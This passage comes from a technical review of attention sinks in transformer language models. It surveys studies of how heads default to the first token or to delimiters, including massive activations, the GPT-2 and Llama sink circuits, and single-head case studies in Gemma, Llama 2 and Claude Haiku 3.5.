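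First-token weight worked worst for OLMo 2. To select 15 percent of the heads in the Instruct version, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the cutoff at 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on another test. On MMLU, 85 percent of the heads therefore gave the first token less than 8 percent of their attention, and fewer than 15 percent would meet the 0.3 standard for a sink. The cutoff for head output length barely changed between tests.

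The heads that make up the 12.2 percent change with each input, so a head that is inactive on one question may be necessary for the next. The percentage also depends on how much accuracy loss is allowed, and heads that a multiple-choice test doesn't need may matter for writing long texts. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing any single head with a strong BOS sink barely affects MMLU scores, but other heads may compensate when only one is missing.

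### How often a head abstains

A head can give sinks much of its attention on average without ever giving them nearly all of it at any one token. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) therefore measured how often each of Mistral 7B's 1,024 heads abstains, meaning that at least 90 percent of its attention at a given token goes to sinks. The text came from four novels, in passages of 2,048 tokens.

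Sinks received 60 percent of all attention, but the median head abstained at only 3.8 percent of tokens. A quarter of the heads abstained at more than 22.6 percent of tokens, and another quarter at less than 0.4 percent. By Gu and colleagues' measure, 97.5 percent of the heads in the same model have a sink. These figures are compatible because a head that gives a sink 60 percent of its attention still gives 40 percent to other tokens, so the sink weakens the head's output without turning it off.

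Oskin defines sinks broadly, as BOS, the first 64 positions of each passage, all newlines, and any token that receives more than 5 percent of the passage's attention. Some of these tokens may be informative, so the true rate of abstention is probably even lower.

Calling this behavior "abstention" also implies a purpose that attention weights alone can't establish. Surveys show how common sinks are and where they occur, but a head that gives BOS 60 percent of its attention could be avoiding writing output, limiting mixing between tokens, or using BOS as a reference for counting. Short value vectors make counting less likely, since a counting head has to read something from BOS, but they fit the other two explanations equally well.

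Oskin also moved the attention that some heads gave to sinks, spreading it evenly over the 64 most recent tokens. In the two layers where Oskin compared this with switching the heads off completely, it harmed the model's predictions more. The sinks in those layers therefore keep out harmful content, which could do harm because it is irrelevant or because it makes the tokens too similar.

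## Studies of single heads

Researchers study single heads closely to learn what a head does when it isn't attending to a sink and what makes it switch, since surveys measure only how much attention goes to sinks. They run the head on texts built for the purpose, compare its scores and value vectors, and sometimes remove its output. Many of the heads they have described act in one situation and are otherwise inactive, attending to a default such as BOS. But some heads have several unrelated jobs, and others attend to ordinary words for reasons unrelated to what those words mean.

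### Induction heads with and without a match

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in a model with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. These heads depend on a head in the layer below. If a text contains "Harry Potter", the lower head copies the identity of "Harry" to the position of "Potter". When "Harry" comes up again, the induction head's query matches this copied information, not the word "Potter" itself, so the head attends to "Potter" and raises the probability that "Potter" comes next.

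The researchers first examined the heads on a single paragraph of a novel, which they considered weak evidence. They then gave the model random tokens repeated three times, so it couldn't rely on which words usually go together, and the heads still found the earlier copies. Their diagrams scale each attention weight by the length of the value vector, so the positions that heads attend to by default nearly disappear.

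A head in GPT-2 small gives a cleaner comparison between resting and matching. In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024) gave the model a random sequence repeated twice and recorded the attention of head L5H1 (layer 5, head 1, counting from zero). The head attended mostly to BOS during the first copy, and during the second it attended mostly to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy. Both copies contain the same tokens, so the tokens alone can't explain the change. GPT-2 has no separate BOS token, but the study's software library, TransformerLens, by default puts the model's end-of-text marker at the start.

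Ji-An and colleagues chose L5H1 because it had the highest matching score in the model. That score measures a head's behaviour during the second copy, so L5H1's behaviour there is expected. Its attention to BOS during the first copy is more informative because it was not used to select the head.

The induction head that D'Angelo and colleagues constructed reads information from the BOS token, but an attention map can't show whether another head does the same. Finding out requires examining the value vector of BOS or running an experiment that removes the head's output.

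Heads that work together on a more complex task also rest. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* examined off-by-one addition, in which the examples in the prompt add one to every sum and the model has to continue the pattern. It found that many of the heads involved attend to BOS, mostly at positions that have no causal effect on the answer. We would expect this if the heads rest when they aren't needed, although a position that doesn't matter for this task could matter for another.

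### The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B

The apostrophe head, which Ran-Milo imitated in his task, is in the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the input is BOS, "I", an apostrophe and "m", the head attends from "m" to the apostrophe and from the other tokens to BOS. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) traces how the head's scores produce this behaviour.

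BOS scores about 2, an apostrophe directly before the query scores about 7, and all other tokens score between about 0 and −12. Such an apostrophe therefore gets about 150 (e⁵) times the weight of BOS. Without one, BOS has the highest score. Tracr's compiled heads also place the default between a match and everything else, but in this head the ordering came from training.

The default depends on how Gemma encodes position. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. Pairs that rotate quickly make the score change sharply from one position to the next, while pairs that rotate slowly contribute almost the same amount at any distance. In one slow pair, nearly all ordinary tokens have the same query and the same key, and BOS has a different key. Ignoring the small rotation, this pair contributes:

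```
ordinary query, ordinary key:  (−4.1 × 11.2) + (11.3 × −3.5) ≈ −85.5
ordinary query, BOS key:       (−4.1 × −2.5) + (11.3 × 1.3)  ≈ +24.9
```

Gemma's queries and keys have 256 entries, so the head divides these numbers by √256, or 16, which gives about −5.3 for an ordinary token and +1.6 for BOS. This one pair of coordinates gives BOS a lead of 6.9 points over other tokens, which multiplies its relative weight by about 1,000. An apostrophe can overcome this lead only when it is directly before the query, a position the head detects with the fast pairs. The head's rule therefore combines content and position, so "attends to apostrophes" is an incomplete description.

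At Gemma's maximum context of about 8,000 tokens, the slowly rotating pair of coordinates has made only a quarter turn, so the default should still work. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues expect it to fail in much longer texts. For a simplified head with a single pair of coordinates, they prove that no setting can keep the head's attention on one target at every distance once the text is long enough.

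*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* examined the same head's value vectors on a short greeting. The vector for BOS was the shortest and the one for the apostrophe the longest, so the head writes little when it attends to BOS and much more when it attends to the apostrophe. Although one short text would normally be weak evidence, these two vectors are the same in every text. The head is in the first layer, where a token's value vector depends only on the token, because no earlier layer has added anything and RoPE doesn't change values.

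Neither study reports switching the head off, so we don't know what purpose it serves in Gemma. One guess is that it may help later layers treat "m" as part of "I'm".

### A Llama 2 head that rests on prose

Head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B is active on code and inactive on Wikipedia text. Guo and colleagues compared three random samples of each kind of text and found that the head attended to a variety of tokens in code. When they set the head's value vectors to zero, the model's prediction error rose substantially on code and barely changed on Wikipedia text. This is direct evidence that the model depends on the head for code but not for Wikipedia text, and such evidence is lacking for the apostrophe head.

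Guo and colleagues identified the kind of text that activates the head, but not a rule for which tokens it attends to when it is active. The switch could work in at least two ways. Earlier layers might mark the current token as part of a program, which would change the head's query and lower the score of the first token. Or the head might use the same kind of query in all text, one that matches something common in code and rare in prose, in which case Wikipedia text contains no match.

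Testing the head on prose that follows a block of code would help to distinguish these explanations. If the switch depends on the current token, the head should be inactive throughout the prose. If it depends on something in the code, the head should stay active, because the code is still in the context.

### Head 1.4 and its several jobs

Head 1.4 (layer 1, head 4) is part of a small model with four attention layers and no feed-forward layers, trained on data that included English text and Python code. Researchers came across the head while studying how the model completes docstrings, the descriptions at the top of Python functions. If a function takes the arguments "load", "size", "files" and "last", and the docstring has already described the first two, the next line should start with "param files". The model predicts the correct argument name about 75 percent of the time.

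The head has two functions in this task. In the list of arguments, at the comma after "size", it attends to "size" and a few other recent tokens, so it acts as a fuzzy previous-token head. In the docstring, at the word "param", it attends to the name that followed an earlier "param", as an induction head would. To check that both functions matter, the researchers replaced the head's output at each of these positions with its output from a run with different names. Both replacements made the model worse at choosing the correct name.

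They then tested what makes the head switch. Each test input consisted of BOS, a token S, three unrelated words, and S again. The table shows where the head attended from the final S.

| Repeated token S | Main target of the head |
|---|---|
| "param", or a newline followed by six spaces | The word after the first S |
| Comma | The comma itself and a few tokens before it |
| Equals sign | The same, with less weight on the sign itself |
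| Most other words, such as "lemon" | BOS |

In the last row, head 1.4 attends to BOS even though the second "lemon" has an earlier copy. A normal induction head would attend to the word after that copy, so the lack of a match doesn't fully explain why heads default to BOS. The head's query at "lemon" must favour BOS over a match that it would have used at "param". The current token doesn't fully determine the behaviour either. At a comma, the head acts as an induction head if an equals sign comes just before it, as in a list of arguments with default values.

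A follow-up study classified about 5 million of the head's attention patterns from 5,000 ordinary training texts, assigning a pattern to a behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95 percent of the attention. Attention to a few recent tokens was the most common behaviour. The next largest groups were attention to BOS or the end-of-sequence token, and patterns that fitted no category. For newlines followed by three or seven spaces, about 87 percent of the patterns fitted no category. Many of these seemed to attend to an earlier newline with deeper indentation, a behaviour that the docstring task had not revealed.

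The same study tested three behaviours by forcing the head to attend only to BOS at the relevant position. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was correct.

| Behaviour | Number of texts | Normal attention | Forced to attend to BOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% |
| Attending to recent tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% |

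At other positions, forcing the head to attend to BOS changed the predictions very little. The method assumes that attending to BOS turns the head off, but some of the damage could come from what the head reads from BOS. This is unlikely to be the main cause because the effects at other positions were small, although the head may already have been attending to BOS at some of them.

### How BOS helps to break a tie

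The docstring task also includes a case with several matches. At the third "param", the names after the two earlier "param"s fit an induction head's query equally well. Head 1.4 prefers the later name. Swapping the model's position vectors between the two names barely changed this preference, although these vectors would be the obvious explanation for it.

The researchers found a better candidate in head 0.4, in the layer below. Its scores are roughly constant, so its weight on BOS falls with distance from the start and can indicate position, as in the hand-built heads.

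Swapping head 0.4's attention patterns between the two names reversed head 1.4's preference. This is direct evidence that a trained head can break a tie with information from a lower head that attends mainly to BOS. Head 1.4 doesn't have to attend to BOS itself to do this. However, the swap exchanged the whole attention pattern, so it doesn't prove that the weight on BOS caused the reversal.

Head 1.2 in the same model uses BOS in a way that resembles counting. From an argument name, it divides its attention between BOS and all copies of that name so far, including the current one. There is one copy in the function definition and two by the docstring, so BOS gets a smaller share in the docstring. The researchers varied the head's attention among these targets and found that only the amount on BOS affected the model's performance. A larger share on BOS changes how strongly later heads attend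 to that name, and the researchers think this helps those heads ignore the copies in the docstring. The effect on the final prediction is small.

### An early head in Claude Haiku 3.5

Heads with several jobs also occur in a much larger commercial model. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic built for examining heads and applies it to four heads or behaviours in the company's model Claude Haiku 3.5. One early head was already known to help calculate the width of a line of text. It attends from a newline to the previous newline, and heads in the layer below supply a count of the characters between them.

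On ordinary text, the same head also attends between the parts of split years and long words. For example, the model's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret". Luger and colleagues checked whether the head treats years, words and newlines as different cases by comparing its queries, keys and outputs. The queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three cases. They regard such clusters as a hint, not proof, because vectors can differ without affecting the attention scores.

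When Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, although the examples had suggested that it handles all years from 1000 to 1999.

A second head shows how hard it can be to tell how many jobs a head has. Earlier work had linked it to multiple-choice questions, in which it attends to the correct answer, but none of the ordinary texts that activate it most strongly contain such questions. The head also copies relevant content in sentiment classification and in dialogues, and its vectors form one continuous cloud without clusters. Luger and colleagues think it probably has a single general job, copying whatever the model has marked as relevant, but they lack a description precise enough to test this.

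### Ordinary tokens as carriers

In any transformer with more than one layer, the vector at a token can contain information about other tokens. Another head in Haiku 3.5 uses this to match rhymes. In a poem, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the newline after "dream", which matches because its vector contains information about the "ee" sound before it. The head then copies the newline, which makes the model more likely to end the line. On an attention map, this would look like a head that attends to a delimiter by default, although both the match and the head's output affect the prediction.

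A harder case is a head that mostly attends between places. In one text about a trip to Zambia, it attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated remark about having a laugh, with a weight of 0.87. Luger and colleagues traced the attention score to features, which are directions in the internal vectors that stand for recognisable concepts. The largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written the Zambia feature into the vector at "a".

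They then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other places and measured the weight on "a" again.

| Place in the text | Weight on "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

This fits a pattern the researchers had found in simpler sentences. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98 percent of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head does this by lowering the scores of cities that do belong. A country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and was nearly unrelated to the keys of foreign ones (0.01).

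The pattern explains why the weight falls when "Zambia" replaces "Ivory Coast" in the text, but it leaves much of the original weight unexplained. Lowering the scores of related places would still leave many unrelated words for the head to attend to, and the pattern doesn't explain why "a" would score highest among them. The median of 0.27 for other countries is also far below 0.87, so something specific to Ivory Coast must contribute. A more direct test would be to delete the Zambia feature from the vector at "a", leave the text unchanged, and check whether the weight falls.

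### Telling the three patterns apart

A large attention weight on an uninformative token can come from an idle head attending to its default target, a head with several functions, or a head reading from a carrier token. The type of token doesn't settle which it is, since a newline can be a sink, a reference point for measuring a line, or the carrier of a rhyme. Oskin's survey counted all newlines as sinks, so a head that compares newlines to find the width of a line would appear inactive whenever it made that comparison.

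Changing the text is more informative. A default should keep its weight when we replace one non-matching word with another, as BOS does for the apostrophe head. The weight on "a" depended heavily on the country mentioned in the text, which is strong evidence that "a" is not a default. A carrier's weight should also change when we alter the word its information came from, even if that word is far from both the query and the carrier.

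Removing the head's output gives a second kind of evidence. This should hurt performance little where the head attends to a special token by default, as on Wikipedia text in Llama 2, and noticeably where the head performs a function, as in all three tests of head 1.4. One head can also show several of these patterns. Head 1.4 performs several functions and attends to BOS when none of them applies, much as BERT's direct-object head defaults to [SEP]. Head 1.4 also reads from carriers when it acts as an induction head.

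### How the choice of heads limits the evidence

Researchers rarely choose these heads at random. Guo and colleagues write that many heads in Llama 2 depend on context, and that they focused on one whose activation conditions were easy to interpret. Luger and colleagues look for heads with extreme values on some measure, and picked the line-width head because its functions separated cleanly. The docstring researchers searched for a task that their four-layer model could do much better than a similar three-layer model. These are sensible ways to find a head we can understand, but we can't use them to estimate how common such heads are.

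Oskin's survey of Mistral 7B suggests that heads with a single clear function are unusual. Oskin sorted each head's non-sink attention into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token, an induction match or the start of a sentence. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of this attention. Across all heads, about half of the non-sink attention went to the current token and to tokens up to 64 positions back that fitted no more specific operation.

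This measure probably makes heads look more mixed than they are. Many of the twelve operations depend on distance, so a head that always finds the verb would count as performing one operation when the verb is two tokens back and another when it is twelve back. Even so, we can't assume that a typical head has a rule as simple as the apostrophe head's.

A case study can also miss part of what a head does. Head 1.4 seemed to have two functions until researchers examined it on ordinary text, and a large share of its patterns is still undescribed. Researchers named the answer-selection head after a task that rarely appears among its strongest examples. Testing a head only on the texts that led to its discovery tends to confirm the first description.

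Evidence on defaults in large models is also limited because Luger and colleagues examined one query and one attended token at a time, which cannot show how other tokens compete for the same attention. Their work leaves open how often heads follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B", and whether this rule is a basic part of how attention works.

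## How a model marks the first position as the default

The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B attends to BOS by default because that token has a distinctive key in the first layer. But most heads are in deeper layers, and many models form sinks at the first position even when it holds an ordinary word. In the models that researchers have examined most closely, an early feed-forward layer marks the first position by writing a few very large numbers into its vector, and heads in later layers respond to that mark. The trigger for the mark differs between models.

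### Massive activations

A token's vector in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 entries, and in the middle layers a typical entry is about 0.2 in size. Sun, Chen and colleagues found a few entries thousands of times larger, up to 2,622 (*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, 2024). They call an entry a massive activation if its size exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median size. Llama 2 7B has at most four, always in coordinates 1415 and 2533. Two are at the first token and two at the first full stop or newline.

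Llama 2 13B and GPT-2 have massive activations only at the first token, while Llama 2 70B and Mixtral also have them at delimiters and at words such as "and" or "of". In Llama 2 7B, these activations appear suddenly in the output of the second layer and stay almost constant until layer 30. From the third layer on, attention concentrates on the tokens that have them.

The sizes of the massive activations barely depend on the text. Over 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. To test whether the model uses this variation, Sun and colleagues overwrote the massive activations in the layer where they first appear. When they substituted the average values, Llama 2 7B predicted text as well as before and still scored about 69 percent on a set of question-answering tests. When they substituted zeros, its predictions became useless and its score fell to 37 percent.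 Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm.

The model therefore depends on these entries, even though they carry almost no information about the text. The size of the collapse is harder to interpret, because zeroing the entries gives later layers a vector unlike any they received in training.

The numbers affect attention through normalisation. Each layer first rescales its input vectors, usually by dividing every entry by the vector's root mean square. Suppose every entry of an ordinary token's vector is 0.2, so that each becomes 1. If the first token's vector is the same except for two entries of 2,622 and 1,547, its root mean square is about 48. The two large entries become 55 and 33, and all the others shrink to 0.004. Almost nothing remains of the word at the first position, so the key and value there are nearly the same in every text.

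### The first key as a bias

The first token's vector may be huge, but its key is not. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys were much shorter than the average for other tokens. *SinkRouter* (2026) also reports that BOS has shorter keys than ordinary tokens. The high attention score must therefore come from the key's direction:

```
score = length of query × length of key × cosine of the angle between them / √d
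```

Suppose a query has length 10, the first token's key has length 4, and the cosine between them is 0.5. Another token's key has length 12, but its cosine with the query is −0.1. If keys have 128 entries, dividing each dot product by √128 gives scores of 1.8 and −1.1, so the first token gets about 17 times as much weight despite its shorter key. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B, where many scores between ordinary tokens were negative, while scores for tokens with massive activations were slightly positive.

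Gu and colleagues found high cosine similarity between the first token's key and the queries of other tokens, so those queries must share a component that points towards that key. The key then acts as a constant bias that raises the first position's attention score for nearly any query.

They tested this idea by training models of about 60 million parameters in which every head had an extra learned key with a value vector fixed at zero. In the ordinary model, 18 percent of heads had a sink at the first token. In the model with the extra key, 73 percent had a sink at that key and none had one at the first token, while the prediction error was almost unchanged. Adding a learned value without a key did not remove the first-token sink. The extra key also made massive activations unnecessary, and Sun and colleagues found the same in a GPT-2 model with an extra key and value in each head.

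The extra key mostly stopped attracting attention when its value vector was large. When Gu and colleagues fixed that vector at length 20 in a single coordinate, only 1.5 percent of heads had a sink at the extra key, and 26 percent had one at the first token again. A good default therefore needs both a key that any query can match and a value vector that adds nothing unwanted to the head's output.

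The addition can be harmless if it is constant, and Su and colleagues describe measurements in which a head's sinks added nearly the same vector to every token.

### How GPT-2 builds its default

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. GPT-2 adds a learned constant to every query and every key, and these constants are also called biases. With b_Q for the query bias and b_K for the key bias, the attention score expands into four terms, before the division by √d:

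```
score(i, j) = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ)     depends on both tokens
            + (W_Q xᵢ) · b_K          depends only on the query token
            + b_Q · (W_K xⱼ)          depends only on the attended token
            + b_Q · b_K               constant
```

The second and fourth terms add the same amount to every position that a query can attend to, so they cancel in the softmax. The first term compares the contents of the two tokens. The third term raises or lowers the score of position j by the same amount for every query token. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that, in most heads in the deeper layers, this term was much larger for the first position than for any other.

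Like the BOS score in the pronoun example, the bonus favours the first position when nothing matches, but a good match can still outscore it.

The bonus comes from GPT-2's learned position vectors. The model turns the first of them into a default in three steps:

1. GPT-2 adds the position vector p₁ to the first token's vector.
2. The first feed-forward layer reads the result and adds its output. The positional part is then roughly p₁ + FFN(p₁), where FFN stands for that layer. Three coordinates of this sum are enormous, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean.
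3. In later layers, W_K converts this sum into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias. The corresponding keys for other positions tend to point away from it.

The expression in step 2 is an approximation, because the feed-forward layer processes the token and position vectors together. Ran-Milo and colleagues compared this approximation with the change that p₁ makes to the output when a real token is present. The cosine similarity was above 0.99 for the feed-forward layer alone, and the median was 0.76 for the whole first layer, including attention and normalisation.

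They then tested the circuit on 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, from ordinary language, mathematics problems and code. They measured the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of each input to the first position, in layers 4 to 11. If attention were spread evenly, this average would be 0.034.

| Change to the model | Weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
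| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all feed-forward layers | 0.283 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Zero the part of W_K that reads the three large coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero the part of W_K that reads three random coordinates | 0.563 |

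GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, which is the vector for the token itself. Erasing the embedding changed almost nothing, while replacing the position vector eliminated the sink. In this model, the default depends on the position, regardless of which token is there.

The two swaps at the output of the first feed-forward layer show that later layers respond to the amplified positional signal, not the original position vector. Swapping the raw position vectors there had hardly any effect, while swapping the amplified signals removed the sink from the first position.

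The query bias explains only part of the sink. Without it, the first position still received more than seven times an even share of attention, so other parts of the queries must also direct attention to it. The test without feed-forward layers is less informative than the others because it disabled every such layer, not only the first.

This circuit is one of several solutions. Llama has neither query biases nor position vectors, yet it forms strong sinks. Gu and colleagues also found sinks in a small model they trained without positional encodings.

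### How the causal mask reveals the first position

A model without position vectors can identify the first position from the causal mask, the rule that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention head's output there is that token's own value vector. At later positions, the output is usually an average of several value vectors.

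Averaging tends to shorten vectors. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* derives a formula for value vectors of length one that all have the same cosine c with a common direction and otherwise point in random directions:

```
expected squared length of the average = c² + (1 − c²) × sum of squared attention weights
```

At the first position, the only attention weight is 1, so the output has length 1. With c² at 0.5 and even attention over ten tokens, the sum of squared weights is 0.1 and the length is about 0.74. Llama 3.1 8B shows the same trend. Without BOS, the output of its first attention layer had an average length of 0.87 at the first position, 0.82 at the second and 0.59 by position 64.

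Length can't be the whole signal, though, because the vectors at the first two positions differ in length by only about 6 percent. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama 2 7B in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*. They multiplied the attention output of an ordinary token by a constant, which lengthened the vector without changing its direction, and no sink formed. They then increased only the difference between that output and the average output for random text. This also changed the vector's direction, and the token became a strong sink.

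Li and colleagues also changed the mask so that the token at index 10 could attend only to itself, like a first token. It immediately became a new sink. This is good evidence that the model doesn't need a token's absolute position to treat it as a sink, because the token was still at index 10 and no BOS had been put there.

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why the unmixed output is so recognisable in Llama 2. Heads in the first layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output differs from what these heads normally produce. One neuron in the first feed-forward layer separated first tokens from all others perfectly. The researchers found this attention behaviour only in Llama 2, so other models may use a different signal.

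The second feed-forward layer then amplifies the difference. In Llama 2 7B, Yona and colleagues found that neurons 7890 and 10411 contributed most to BOS's vector. Removing the neurons they identified made the vector much shorter. Li and colleagues identified neuron 7890 by its unusually large weights. It responds strongly to the first token and writes mainly to a few coordinates, including 2533, where Sun, Chen and colleagues had found massive activations two years earlier. The three studies thus found the same few parts of the model using different methods.

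The result hardly depends on which word comes first. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* reports that after two layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's vector pointed in almost the same direction across 1,024 texts, even without BOS. Later heads can therefore use an ordinary first word as a fixed default, just as they use BOS.

Massive activations are a common way to produce this fixed direction, but not the only one. Later layers need a vector they can distinguish from the others, whether or not its values are large. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* reports another experiment, in which a model with about a billion parameters was trained with 16 coordinates reserved for the first token and the rest used by all other tokens. This model formed more sinks than the ordinary model, although its vectors were much shorter.

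### What happens when tokens repeat

If a model identifies the first token by the fact that nothing else is mixed into its attention output, it should also mistake copies of that token for the first one, because averaging identical value vectors gives the same vector.

Gu and colleagues found no first-token sinks in Llama and Mistral when the input was one repeated token. They proved that in models with RoPE, the first attention layer gives every copy the same output. The feed-forward layer then treats the copies identically, and the same happens in each later layer. Every position therefore gets the massive activations that normally mark only the first, so none stands out as a default. In a model without positional encodings, each of t copies gets an attention weight of exactly 1/t.

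GPT-2 XL, which has position vectors, kept most of its sinks in this test, as we would expect if it has the same circuit as the smallest GPT-2.

A model can also mistake a later token for the first one in normal use. Language models asked to repeat a word many times sometimes stop and produce unrelated text. Yona and colleagues trace this failure to the marking of the first token. If a five-token instruction precedes the repeated word and attention is even, the instruction gets half the weight after five copies but only 0.5 percent after 1,000. The researchers prove that as the number of copies grows, the last copy's vector approaches the one the word would have if it were the entire input, so the model marks that copy as a first token.

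| Model | Repetitions needed to produce a sink |
|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 |

In each model, the repeated tokens activated the same neurons as BOS, and removing those neurons shortened the vectors of both. This is stronger evidence than similar attention maps alone. But the explanation is incomplete, because some tokens in Llama 2, such as "Another", "bit" and "dust", did not become sinks however often they were repeated.

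A milder version of the test repeated only the first token of an otherwise normal text. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* reports that in Llama 3.2 1B, going from one BOS to eight raised the prediction error by 0.70, while going from one copy of the first ordinary token to eight, without BOS, raised it by 0.34. The researchers conclude that a default based on position is more stable than one based on BOS. But the difference may instead arise because repeated words occur in real text, whereas the model has probably never seen a row of BOS tokens.

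### Whether the token or the position matters

In GPT-2, the attention sink forms at the first position regardless of which token is there. Llama's sink also depends mainly on position, but BOS helps in the earliest layers. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* measured the share of heads with a sink at the first position, with and without BOS, using the same 0.3 cutoff as Gu and colleagues.

| Model | All layers, with BOS | All layers, without BOS | Third layer onward, with BOS | Third layer onward, without BOS |
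|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.7% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.3% | 79.5% | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.1% | 89.8% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87.5% | 1.9% | 87.9% | 1.9% |

In Llama, BOS has a recognisable embedding from the start, while an ordinary first token must pass through two layers before later heads can use it as a default. From the third layer on, both work equally well as defaults. Mistral 7B v0.3 depends on BOS, and its sink at the first position almost completely disappears without it.

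The researchers attribute the difference to sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to a limited number of recent ones. They argue that Mistral never learned to mark the first position because the first token can't serve as a default once the window has moved past it. They did not test this explanation, and two earlier results count against it. Gu and colleagues trained small models with sliding windows that still formed sinks at the first position if the window was large enough. Yona and colleagues found that ordinary repeated tokens can activate the BOS neurons in Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which shouldn't happen if only the BOS embedding can trigger them.

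Gu and colleagues found a sink rate of 75 percent for Mistral 7B on random tokens, which is also hard to reconcile with the table. The versions of Mistral may differ, and running the same test on several of them would show whether that explains the discrepancy.

Training data is a better-supported explanation for differences between models. When Gu and colleagues trained small models on text with the same token always in second or third place, the sink moved from the first position to that token. However, a sink can form at the first position without a constant token there. When the researchers put a random token at the start of every training text, the share of heads with a sink at that position rose from 18 to 27 percent.

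When the first two tokens were both random, the sink moved to the second: 14 percent of heads used the second token as the sink, and 2 percent used the first. The second token was neither constant nor first, so neither property can explain this result. Both random tokens were useless for predicting the text, which may have made them suitable defaults, but that doesn't explain why more heads used the second.

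BOS also makes the sink form faster. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* compares models with about a billion parameters, trained on the same data with and without BOS. After 20 billion tokens, 36 percent of heads had a sink at the first position in the model with BOS, compared with 10 percent in the model without it. After 100 billion tokens, the figures were 77 percent with BOS and 80 percent without it, so with enough training, position alone was sufficient for the sink to form.

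Marking the default by position may have been especially useful for Llama 2 because most of its training chunks began with a token other than BOS. A model that marked only BOS as the default would often have had no default at the first position. GPT-2 could mark the first position with its learned position vectors, while Llama had to rely on the difference that the causal mask creates between that position and later ones.

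## Evidence that special tokens and delimiters carry information

Unlike a fixed first token, a comma in the middle of a sentence can attend to the tokens before it, so its vector may contain information that later heads use. A head that attends heavily to delimiters may be using this information, as a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 seemed to use the Zambia feature at the word "a".

### A two-step route through a delimiter

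For a delimiter to carry information, one head has to gather it there and a head in a later layer has to read it. Suppose a model reads a short restaurant review and must then give a rating:

```
The soup was cold , so we left . Rating :
             cold→,                         layer 5: the comma gathers
                  ,────────────────────→:   layer 12: the colon reads
```

The arrows show the direction information moves, and the layer numbers are arbitrary. In layer 5, a head at the comma attends to "cold" and adds something like "negative" to the comma's vector. In layer 12, a head at the colon attends to the comma and copies that information, which makes a low rating more likely. The second head never attends to "cold", so on an attention map it would look like an idle head that attends to punctuation by default.

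A better test of whether this route exists than deleting the comma would leave it in the text and change only the information in its vector. If a head gives the comma 0.6 of its attention, deleting the comma multiplies the weight of every other token by 2.5. That changes the head's output even if the comma's value vector is zero, so a changed output would not prove that the route exists.

### Sentiment at commas

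In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a direction in the models' internal vectors that runs from negative to positive sentiment. They removed it while a model classified sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The model lost 76 percent of its above-chance accuracy when they removed the direction at every token, and 36 percent when they removed it only at commas. If a model got 90 percent right where guessing would get 50, these losses would be about 30 and 14 percentage points.

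A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have moved the information there from other words. Removing only one direction from the comma's vector, while leaving the comma in place, gives strong evidence that the information is stored there. The removal could also change the comma's key and so redirect some attention, but that effect would still depend on sentiment information at the comma. Tigges and colleagues found the same kind of summary at names, so delimiters are not the only tokens that carry this information.

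The figure for commas may be too low, because the test removes only one direction. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single direction may not fully capture sentiment. If so, some sentiment information would have remained at the commas.

### Keeping only the separators

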